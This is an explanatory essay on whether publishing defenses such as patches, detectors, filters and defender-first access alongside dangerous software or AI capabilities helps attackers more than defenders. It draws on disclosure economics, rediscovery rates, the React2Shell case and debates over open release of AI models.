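# Does releasing defenses with a dangerous capability help attackers more than defenders?

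## How a defense can help an attacker

People who publish something that others could misuse often publish a defense with it. A software company that discloses a security flaw supplies a patch, which changes the software to remove the flaw. A company that releases an AI model able to write fake news articles may add a tool for spotting them, and a company whose model is good at breaking into computers may let defenders use it first. These defenses protect the people who adopt them, but they can also give attackers new information, which leaves everyone else facing better-informed attackers. Security specialists have debated for decades when the protection is worth that risk. Those debates were mostly about patches, and much of the vocabulary for discussing AI releases comes from them.

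### One flaw from discovery to attack

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses one. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) presents an early model of a vulnerability's life, with seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. In scripting, somebody automates the attack so that people with little skill can carry it out. Death comes when so few vulnerable systems remain, or so few attackers care, that the flaw stops mattering. The first three states always come in that order, but the other four can come in any order. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers used, and found that only 16% followed the most common sequence of events.

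React2Shell, a vulnerability from late 2025, went from first report to attacks in under a week. It affected the part of React, a free code library for building websites, that runs on a website's server. An outsider could send the server a specially made request and get it to run commands they chose, without logging in. Lachlan Davidson found the flaw and reported it on November 29 to Meta, the company that created React. According to React's timeline (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. By December 1 there was a fix, and the React team began working with hosting companies, which run websites for customers, to test it and set up temporary protections. On December 3 the team published the fix and announced the flaw.

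In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder of a vulnerability tells the vendor first and the public later, usually when a patch is ready. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* describes this as the normal practice today. Economists and security researchers have long disagreed about the older alternative, *full disclosure*, in which the finder tells everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists.

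Until December 3, React2Shell was a *zero-day*, which RAND, a research institute, defines as a vulnerability with no publicly released fix. Others use the term only for flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about, as *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* does (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, from the AI company Anthropic). RAND's definition is more useful for judging a release, because users can't install a patch that hasn't been released, even if the vendor knows about the flaw. Once the fix was out, React2Shell became an *N-day*, a vulnerability that is public or patched but still present on systems that have not been updated.

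A patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and who has to install it depends on how the software reaches its users. For this reason, *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, distinguishes "fix ready" from "fix deployed". A vendor that runs its software as an online service can install the patch itself, and its customers need not even hear of the flaw. Customers who run their own copies have to learn of the patch and then install it. Most React users were in that position, and for some the flaw was also harder to detect. Next.js, a popular framework, includes its own copy of React, so many of the tools that site owners use to find vulnerable components did not recognize Next.js as affected, as Davidson (2025) explained in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*.

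The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given system installing it. Willis (2025), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, calls an early part of it the "upstream patch gap", when one company has a fix ready but the companies that build on its product have not yet passed it on. Ordinary delays follow, which Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh described as early as 2000. News of a patch takes time to spread, careful organizations test the patch before installing it, and others install it late or never. Researchers often summarize the whole process with a *remediation half-life*, the time it takes owners to fix half of the affected systems. According to the security company Sophos, the Shadowserver Foundation still counted more than 165,000 vulnerable internet addresses five days after the React patch.

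Attackers needed far less time. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement. According to Davidson, the first genuine public exploit appeared after about 30 hours, and code shared before then did not exploit the real flaw. CERT/CC treats a public exploit and an observed attack as separate events and assumes no causal link between them, because attackers may have exploits they never publish. *Time to exploit* is the time from the patch or disclosure to the first observed attack, and is negative if the attack came first.

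JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reconstructs the attacks on one site owner's server in Japan. Two days after the disclosure, an intruder installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, other intruders added several backdoors, and somebody replaced the website with a warning in four languages that it needed the patch. A user of the site noticed the change and reported it. The server's logs contained suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses.

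### Reading the flaw off the patch

To remove a flaw, a patch has to change the faulty part of the program, so anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them and work out what was wrong. This is called *patch diffing*, and it is why Xiao and colleagues write that "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug". An attacker who would have had to search the whole program, without knowing whether it contained a flaw, can now search only the part that changed, and the vendor has in effect confirmed that something there was worth fixing.

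A lock maker that recalls a faulty part is in much the same position. Customers who send in their locks are safer, but burglars can compare the old and new versions to see which part was replaced, which helps them open the old lock but not the new one. A patch can likewise protect people who install it and at the same time endanger those who haven't. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. The patch protected anyone who had installed it by then.

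Maintainers can try to make it harder to find a flaw by studying its fix. The React fix came inside a change of roughly 700 lines, much of it unrelated, and the security company Miggo infers that this was deliberate camouflage that gave defenders about 30 extra hours. The React team said publicly that it would hold back further details until the rollout was complete. Some vendors go further and fix flaws without announcing them, but owners who do not know that an update matters have less reason to install it quickly.

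In open-source projects, where developers discuss changes in public, the fix may also be visible before anyone can conveniently install it. The maintainers of a web library for the programming language OCaml received a report of a flaw on August 11, 2026, posted a proposed fix on August 14 and released the corrected version on August 20, according to Luxembourg's incident response center (CIRCL, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, who saw probes for this type of flaw on a website about ten minutes after the fix was posted. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for hints, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the posted fix prompted the probes, and a probe is not a break-in. Users waited six days after the fix was posted for a release, and those who got the library through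 Debian, a version of Linux that packages other people's software, waited longer. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every packaged version as vulnerable after the corrected one was out.

A patch can also draw attention to the code around it. On December 11, React (2025) announced two more vulnerabilities, which researchers had found while trying to get around the first fix. Neither let an attacker run commands on the server, and the original fix still worked, but people who had updated the week before had to update again.

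### Who has to act

An AI developer that releases a risky capability can release four main kinds of defense with it. They differ in how many people must act before anyone is safer.

A fix usually requires the most steps. If a company's AI model finds flaws in other people's software, the company can submit patches, but the maintainers have to accept and publish them, and then everyone who runs the software has to install them. A fix to the AI model itself is simpler if the developer runs the model on its own computers. It is much less effective for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because people can keep using the old version.

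A *detector* is a tool that tries to recognize misuse or machine-made content. It leaves the work to the potential victims or someone acting for them. A school or a social media company has to run it, and a person or a rule then has to act on the result, which may be wrong. In the React case, the scanners that looked for unpatched sites were detectors of a sort. Davidson thought they were very effective at finding those sites, but warned that many of their alarms might be false because some hosting companies had already protected their customers in ways the scanners could not detect. If a detector is public, attackers can also run it and find out what it misses.

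Filters and similar safeguards require the least from the public. The developer blocks certain requests or outputs on its own service, which protects potential victims even if they have never heard of the safeguard. This works only while people have to use that service, because anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can turn a filter off. In the React case, the closest equivalent to a filter was the temporary protections at hosting companies. Davidson credited them with helping vulnerable sites from the moment of publication, while the React team told owners not to depend on them and to update anyway. Such protections could also disrupt service. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) linked an outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, to its emergency measures against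 React2Shell.

The remaining option is *defender-first release*, which gives selected defenders a head start by sharing the capability, or knowledge of a flaw, with them before anyone else. CyberScoop reported that the React team gave hosting companies a head start, and that many had acted before the public announcement. This helped their customers, who did not have to do anything, but not people running the same software on their own machines. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it valuable for finding and repairing flaws. It withheld the details of most of the flaws the model had found because, by its count, over 99% were still unpatched. A head start helps only to the extent that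 the chosen defenders find flaws, repair them and get the repairs to everyone else before attackers catch up.

### Harm with the release and harm without it

The *net harm* of a release is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it over the same period, counting everyone affected. On this measure, a release is worth making if its net harm is below zero. A rise in attacks after a release is not enough to show net harm, because attacks might have risen as much without it.

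The two comparisons can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a few attackers already know of a flaw and use it to break into 10 systems a month. The vendor publishes a patch, other attackers work out the flaw from it, and break-ins jump to 300 in the first month. As owners install the patch, the number falls to 100, then 50, then back to 10 a month for the rest of the year, for a total of 540. Someone comparing the month before the patch with the month after would see a thirtyfold rise.

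If the vendor had kept quiet, the original attackers might have gone on as before and broken into 120 systems over the year. In that case, the patch caused 420 extra break-ins. But another attacker might have found the same flaw after six months without the vendor's help, which is called *independent discovery*. If that had pushed break-ins to 200 a month for the rest of the year, the year's total without the patch would have been 1,260, so the patch prevented 720. The observed attacks are the same in both cases.

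A second confusion comes from not distinguishing between releasing the capability alone, releasing it with a defense, and releasing neither. For a software flaw, the capability is knowledge of the flaw. Suppose announcing the flaw without a patch would have led to 300 break-ins a month.

| What the vendor publishes | Break-ins in a year if nobody else finds the flaw | Break-ins in a year if another attacker finds it after six months |
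|---|---|---|
| The flaw alone | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| The flaw with a patch | 540 | 540 |
| Neither | 120 | 1,260 |

The patch cuts break-ins from 3,600 to 540 whatever other attackers are doing, so a vendor that is going to announce the flaw should certainly include it. Whether to announce the flaw at all is a separate question. A developer that says its safeguards make a release much safer may be right, but it may have compared the release only with a more reckless one rather than with no release. It is also a mistake to assume that withholding does no harm, since others may be close to the same discovery. Owners who patch late may be worse off than if the vendor had kept quiet, even in a year when total break-ins fall because the patch prevents hundreds elsewhere.

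Nobody can observe the same period both with and without a release, so evidence about net harm is always partly indirect. Economic models show which quantities determine whether a release helps, given their assumptions. Attack records show when somebody first noticed an attack, which is at best the latest possible date for when attacks began (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*). Measurements of exploit timing and patch installation show how long systems stay exposed. Experiments can establish what a person or an AI model can do with a patch or a detector under known conditions, but not how many real attackers would do it. Cases in which AI developers paired a capability with a defense show what they did and what followed, but what would have happened otherwise still has to be estimated.

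## Economic models of disclosure and patching

Whether a patch prevents more break-ins than it causes depends heavily on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) presents an economic model built around that question. People usually justified hunting for flaws by arguing that it is better for a defender to find one than for an attacker to. Rescorla agreed, but pointed out that if the defender keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw.

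### If nobody else would have found the flaw

In Rescorla's model, if a researcher is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program and tells the vendor, the vendor publishes the flaw and a patch together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and break into machines until owners have installed the patch or the attackers have moved on. Rescorla calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub, for public exploitation.

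If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw later and use it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the public phase follows as before. Silence therefore costs C_priv + C_pub if an attacker finds the flaw, and nothing if nobody does. Writing p for the probability that an attacker finds it, disclosure lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

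p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, disclosure is better only if p, the chance of rediscovery, is above 80%. If the two phases do equal damage, the threshold is 50%. Rescorla expected the secret phase to do less damage because fewer attackers know about the flaw, so in the model silence is better unless rediscovery is very likely. This is true even though some of the model's assumptions favor disclosure, such as treating everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker when some would be researchers.

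To estimate p, Rescorla used ICAT, a database of published flaws run by the US standards agency NIST. Rescorla reasoned that if people find a program's flaws in random order, the chance that two of them find the same flaw depends on how fast they are using up the supply. If the supply is shrinking, people should find fewer flaws as the program ages. Rescorla looked at four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline. Grouping flaws by the year they entered the software showed a clear decline only for those from 1999.

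Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a downward trend, with an average of 48.6 months before someone found a given flaw. At a constant rate, that is a 22% chance of discovery per year (1 − e^(−12/48.6)). Rescorla considered the pooled estimate of the discovery rate too high, because the data covered only a few years and missed flaws that took longer to surface. The data were also consistent with a supply of flaws that was not shrinking. In that case p would be close to zero, and almost every disclosure would do more harm than good.

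If every flaw is eventually discovered, silence still delays the damage, and economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. Using the pooled estimate and discounting future costs by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher. Discounting by 12% a year raises the requirement to 52%. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10%, because heavy use of a secret flaw tends to expose it, and cited a claim that flaws are disclosed about a month after discovery on average.

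That estimate of the secret phase is the weakest part of the argument. Tödtmann (2004) objected on a cryptography mailing list that Rescorla had pictured a small group of attackers working by hand, when they could instead release a worm, a program that spreads by itself, before anyone else knew of the flaw. Later evidence suggests that a secret can last far longer than a month. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a collection of zero-day exploits, found that their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. People who guard an exploit carefully may break into few machines with it, but Rescorla acknowledged that attackers with a secret flaw are likely to choose valuable targets.

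Rescorla found no benefit in the data large enough to justify the effort spent finding flaws, but did not claim to have proved that disclosure is harmful. The conclusion covered the routine publication of familiar types of flaw. It did not cover research into new types of flaw or new defenses, or the disclosure of flaws that attackers were already using, which helps current victims at once.

### When searching gets easier for everyone

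Rescorla's model takes the difficulty of finding flaws as given. Two years earlier, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson (2002) asked what happens when that difficulty changes for both attackers and defenders. Anderson focused on whether publishing a program's source code makes it less secure, but presented the argument as applying to anything that makes a system easier or harder to inspect.

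Software testers find the easy bugs first and remove them, so the remaining bugs take longer and longer to find. In a large program with many bugs, after t hours of testing, the chance that the next test will hit a remaining bug is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. An attacker looking for a way in is also testing the program, so each of the attacker's tests has roughly the same chance of finding a bug.

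Now suppose that the vendor hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. This cuts the attacker's chance of success on each test by a factor of λ. But the vendor's testers worked under the same handicap, so their t hours achieved only what t/λ hours would have achieved with the code in view, and they left more bugs behind. The attacker's chance is then

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

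which is what it was before. By the same reasoning, a tool that makes bugs easier to find helps both sides equally, provided both have had it all along.

A new tool does not meet that condition, because defenders did their past testing without it. Extending Anderson's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose testers have spent 100,000 hours on a program when a tool arrives that makes searching 100 times faster. An attacker with the tool initially has 100 times the previous chance of success. Defenders who start using it at the same time can halve that chance with 1,000 hours of testing, which is equivalent to 100,000 hours without the tool. Returning the chance to its old level takes about 99,000 hours with the tool. Computers may complete those hours quickly, but until they do, the attacker is better off than before the tool existed.

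Anderson described several other ways the balance can tip. The most important for security was that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to remove them all. For example, a program might have a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker would find one of them after about 1,000 hours, but a defender who searched for a million hours would have only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that same bug. In such a program, patching one more flaw barely slows an attacker searching from scratch, while publishing the patch reveals to every attacker a flaw they would probably have missed.

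Anderson's equality also depends on bugs disappearing as soon as testers find them. In practice there is a patch gap, which gives attackers an advantage.

### Who can act on the news

Swire, a law professor, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that the case for disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He used this to explain two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say that "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire argued that each is right in its own setting.

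| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire concluded that disclosure does more for defenders when many outsiders need the information and there is no private way to get it to them. The maker of a program with millions of users is in this situation, because it cannot reach only the friendly users or make them install anything. An army, by contrast, can tell its own troops privately where its minefields are and order them to act, so publishing the positions helps the enemy and gains the army nothing.

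Secrecy also works less well for software because attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden trap may catch the first soldier to cross a field, but someone who buys a mass-market program can easily attack it at home thousands of times and learn from each failure. Swire gives firewalls and encryption methods as other examples. Where attackers can keep probing, secrets tend not to last, so disclosure gives them less new information.

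According to Swire, open-source advocates assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, that it leads to better defenses, and that those defenses reach other people. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Attackers learn a great deal from a patch for a flaw that nobody else knew about, so it falls under Swire's category of information sharing, for which his model gives no general answer. Whether releasing the patch helps attackers more than defenders then depends on how many owners install it and how soon. Swire's table is therefore more useful for sorting cases than for deciding the hard ones.

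### Vendors that would rather wait

All of this assumes that a vendor who hears about a flaw will fix it. In Anderson's experience, many vendors kept quiet until something such as television coverage forced them to act. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and the vendor spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the timing of disclosure and patching. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, but delay leaves customers exposed for longer to attackers who may find the flaw themselves. Since the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, it usually takes longer to patch than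 would be best for everyone overall.

Permanent secrecy does not correct this, because the vendor faces no deadline. Instant disclosure puts pressure on the vendor but exposes customers before even the fastest vendor could have a patch ready. In the model, the best policy generally sets a deadline between these extremes, sooner than the vendor would like. Sometimes the threat of disclosure then leads the vendor to release its patch just as the deadline arrives, so no customer faces a public flaw without a fix.

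The paper also considers the objection that hurried vendors will write bad patches, and finds that more time does not always produce better ones. In another version of the model, some customers can protect themselves with temporary workarounds. This makes an earlier deadline more attractive, but can increase total damage because customers who cannot use the workarounds are left exposed.

Because good data was lacking, Rescorla had set aside the idea that disclosure embarrasses vendors into writing more secure software. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the narrower idea that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and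 a half. If that chance stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

These were ordinary cases, not an experiment, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show. Still, the finding supports the main assumption behind disclosure deadlines, that vendors respond to them. It covers only when vendors release patches, not when customers install them.

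### How often two people find the same flaw

These arguments all depend on how often different people independently find the same flaw, which two teams estimated in 2017. Ablon and Bogart based their estimate on exploits that a single group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found about 0.87% of the flaws behind such a stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

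Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found rediscovery to be more common. The overall rate was 12.7% in their collection of flaws from several large software projects, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome web browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. In both, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first finder's disclosure. Some discussions still use a higher range of 15% to 20% from the paper's first version. The authors replaced that version after Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, announced that they had found two mistakes.

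The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so their figure omits attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet, and may be too low. Lawfare noted that their dataset was small and might be unusual. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to get them fixed, so many of the second finders were presumably researchers whose discoveries would have done no harm. But people stop finding a flaw once it is fixed, so the rate might have been higher if the flaws had stayed unfixed. Their figure is also not strictly a yearly one, although the concentration of rediscoveries in the first month suggests that a one-year figure would not be much lower.

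Either estimate makes Rescorla's condition hard to meet. If the chance of rediscovery is 12.7%, secret exploitation has to do almost seven times as much damage as public exploitation for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 5.7%, it has to do more than 16 times as much. But these estimates cover roughly a year, while Rescorla's p is the chance of rediscovery over the software's whole remaining life. With the 40% that Ablon and Bogart found over 14 years, secret exploitation has to do only one and a half times as much damage.

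### An illustration with numbers

Rescorla's condition uses a single quantity for the cost of public exploitation, but that cost depends on how quickly attackers build an exploit and how quickly owners install the patch. The following example uses simple assumptions instead of real data to illustrate how those two speeds determine whether releasing a patch is better than staying silent for a year.

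Suppose the vendor releases a patch on day 0, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every h days. The share still unpatched after t days is 2^(−t/h). Attackers have a working exploit from day T onward. Adding up the unpatched share for every day after T gives the exposure, which is the number of days that an average machine spends unpatched while attackers can exploit the flaw:

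exposure with release = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)

If the half-life is 45 days and an exploit appears after 16 days, this is 64.9 × 0.782, or 50.7 machine-days per machine. Both times are close to figures that researchers have measured.

If the vendor says nothing, no machine gets the patch. Attackers may find the flaw at any time during the year, at a constant rate, and from then until the end of the year every machine is exposed. Write q for the chance that they find it within the year. The rate that produces this chance is r = −ln(1 − q), and the average exposure is

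exposure with secrecy = 365 × (1 − q/r)

Releasing the patch is better when secrecy would produce more exposure. The break-even point is the value of q at which the two exposures are equal. It is about 26% for a half-life of 45 days and an exploit after 16 days. At q = 0.2645, r = 0.3072 and the exposure under secrecy is 365 × (1 − 0.2645/0.3072) = 50.7 days, the same as under release. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

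| Half-life of unpatched machines | Attackers have an exploit after | Exposure with release, in machine-days per machine | Release is better if the yearly chance of independent discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 16 days | 50.7 | 26% |
| 45 days | half a day | 64.4 | 33% |
| 15 days | 16 days | 10.3 | 5.6% |
| 15 days | half a day | 21.1 | 11% |
| 2 days | 16 days | 0.011 | 0.006% |
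| 2 days | half a day | 2.4 | 1.3% |

With a half-life of 45 days, releasing the patch is worse than a year of silence at all three estimates of rediscovery (Ablon and Bogart's 5.7%, Herr and colleagues' 12.7%, and the 22% from Rescorla's pooled data). With a half-life of two days, releasing it is better at all three, even if attackers need only half a day. With a half-life of 15 days, the two options are close. If attackers take 16 days, the break-even rediscovery rate is almost exactly 5.7%. If they take half a day, release is worse at 5.7% but slightly better at 12.7%.

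When owners patch slowly, speeding up patching reduces exposure much more than slowing down attackers. At a patching half-life of 45 days, giving attackers an exploit 15.5 days earlier adds only about 14 machine-days of exposure, because most machines would still have been unpatched on day 16. Cutting the half-life to 15 days removes about 40 machine-days, whether the exploit arrives early or late. When owners patch within days, the attackers' speed accounts for most of the difference in exposure. With a half-life of two days, all but one machine in 256 will be patched before an exploit exists if attackers need 16 days to build one.

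### What AI changes in the calculation

AI can make releasing a patch more dangerous, because a model that can read a patch and write an exploit shortens T. It can also make silence more dangerous, because a model that can search a program for unknown flaws raises q, the chance of independent discovery. In the 15-day case, cutting T from 16 days to half a day raises the break-even point from 5.6% to 11%. If q starts at 5.6%, releasing the patch would be better if the same advance in AI more than doubled q, but silence would be better if it raised q by only half. AI can therefore make either choice better, and its effect can differ between two programs whose owners patch at different speeds.

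A later economic model points to the same dependence. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a software vendor decides whether to release an update, users decide whether to install it, and a hacker looks for ways to attack them. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day costs the hacker little. More software would meet this condition if AI made the search cheap.

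AI may also weaken Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla noted that if everyone found them in the same order, a flaw that one researcher kept quiet about would soon be found again. Random order is plausible for human searchers because different people tend to look in different places, but many people running the same AI model on the same code would probably find more of the same flaws. The 2017 estimates date from a time when people did most of the searching, so they may be too low for software that attackers now search with AI.

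### What the illustration leaves out

The example treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous, although a published flaw usually attracts more attackers than a secret one. Suppose each exposed machine-day is three times as dangerous after a release as after an attacker finds the flaw alone. With a half-life of 45 days and an exploit after 16 days, the break-even chance of discovery rises from 26% to about 70%. If it is ten times as dangerous, even certain discovery would not justify the release over a one-year period. With a half-life of two days and an exploit after half a day, the same tenfold difference raises the break-even chance from 1.3% to 13%, close to the rate that Herr and colleagues measured, so quick patching alone no longer determines whether the release is justified.

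Looking further ahead than a year has the opposite effect. Almost all the exposure from a release comes in the first year, while a secret flaw can keep endangering every machine for as long as the software is in use. Over two years, the break-even point for the 45-day half-life falls from 26% to about 7% a year if attackers need 16 days, and from 33% to about 9% if they need half a day. Both lower figures lie between the two teams' estimates, so the case for silence in the slow-patching rows depends partly on counting only the first year. However, the example also assumes that nobody ever releases a patch after noticing the attackers. This exaggerates the danger of silence, especially over longer periods.

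Installing a patch takes staff time, interrupts service and sometimes breaks something. Rescorla assumed that this burden would be about the same whether a researcher or an attacker found the flaw first, and left it out of the main comparison. The burden differs when disclosure is compared with keeping the flaw secret, because owners then have nothing to install unless somebody else finds the flaw.

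## Whether AI releases resemble software patches

The economic models of disclosure assume that a vendor can write a patch and that installing it ends the danger, but both assumptions may be false for many misuses of AI. The debate about releasing AI models nevertheless borrowed heavily from software security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (responsible disclosure is another name for coordinated disclosure). Critics who wanted the model released immediately also cited software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI research.

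Their test is whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help people prevent misuse. The test leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so research can fail it and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain from a publication

Publishing knowledge does not help attackers who would have obtained it anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover the knowledge independently, as in Rescorla's model, or get it from other attackers.

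Researchers often add that another team would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five teams each publish because they expect the other four to. Each is right about the others, but attackers would have had to wait if all five had held back.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. If a paper only describes a method, they must still write the code and pay for the computing, while a finished tool leaves them little to do. Some defensive knowledge, such as a detector's design, is also useful for attack, but offensive knowledge does not always help defenders. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

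The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what is published. Ready-made exploit code helps even beginners, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable groups. A single AI release can help several groups at once, because the ideas help strong research teams, the code helps weaker ones, and the model's trained parameters, or weights, help people who cannot afford to train it. So even if a hostile government could have built the same model itself, releasing it can still help the many less capable attackers who could not.

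### What defenders need

Defenders may also already know about the problem. News of a hidden software flaw helps them, but a warning about an obvious danger adds little. If the news is useful, the benefit depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to distribute.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that software vendors can often produce a patch for a flaw within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that it often reaches users automatically. They contrasted this with a weakness in master-key lock systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system by hand in every affected building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.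 For some viruses, such as HIV, there was no vaccine to distribute.

AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because AI can imitate people and so exploit how people interact. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a phone fraud in which criminals used AI to fake the voice of a company's chief executive. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Warning everyone about fake voices could also make them distrust real ones.

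They doubted that detectors would solve this. Attackers can train an AI system to evade a detector, and even a good detector may be impractical. Checking phone calls for fake voices could mean monitoring private conversations, and it would sometimes flag genuine callers. Some of the most likely defenders, such as Facebook, also employed many AI researchers who might have found the same ideas without help.

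Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples rather than counting cases, so the size of the fraction is unknown. Some social weaknesses have simple remedies. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, which would stop many voice frauds however good the imitation, but a family that gets a frightening call at night is harder to protect.

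The conclusion also depends on what the misuse targets. If an AI model helps people find software flaws, patches are still the main defense, so the comparison with software fits much better than it does for fake voices.

Sometimes the AI system itself needs repair. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved that a developer will eventually close off a finite set of attacks if every remaining attack keeps some chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Even then, if new attacks keep appearing, the system may never be safe from all of them at once. Repairs also don't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

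### The case for releasing the models

Supporters of open release argued in 2019 that secrecy would achieve little. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had reproduced many of GPT-2's results. Training their version cost about $50,000 at cloud computing prices. Rowan Zellers made a similar argument in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. The largest version of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger.

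They also argued that defenders need the models. Zellers thought letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights would either fail to prevent misuse or obstruct work on defenses. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* announced a text model called CTRL. It explicitly made the comparison with information security and said researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse.

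The replication was weaker evidence against secrecy than it seemed. Gokaslan and colleagues adapted Grover's published code, reused most of its settings, and got computing power from Google. The Grover team's openness had made the replication easier, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to consider the whole field's policy. The $50,000 cost would also have deterred many small-time fraudsters, though not a government. Still, the replication showed that one company could not keep such a model scarce for long while others were publishing similar work.

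The argument that defenders need access is stronger, but it supports giving the weights to researchers more clearly than giving them to everyone. Zellers and colleagues themselves initially shared the largest Grover model only with researchers who applied. Zellers also thought the danger was limited because people still had to work hard to steer the text. Salesforce promoted CTRL as giving users more control over the text it generated. Shevlane and Dafoe cited this kind of progress as a reason to judge a whole line of research, including the models likely to follow, instead of one model's current weaknesses.

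### Risk compared with what already exists

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make arguments about replication and existing tools more precise. They defined *marginal risk* as the additional risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. To assess it, an analyst should

1. identify the threat and who might carry it out;
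2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown that open models made things worse, though they were not necessarily wrong.

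In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. But they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could customize open models to depict a particular person, run them on a phone or laptop, and easily get around any safeguards. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that software is easier to defend than people.

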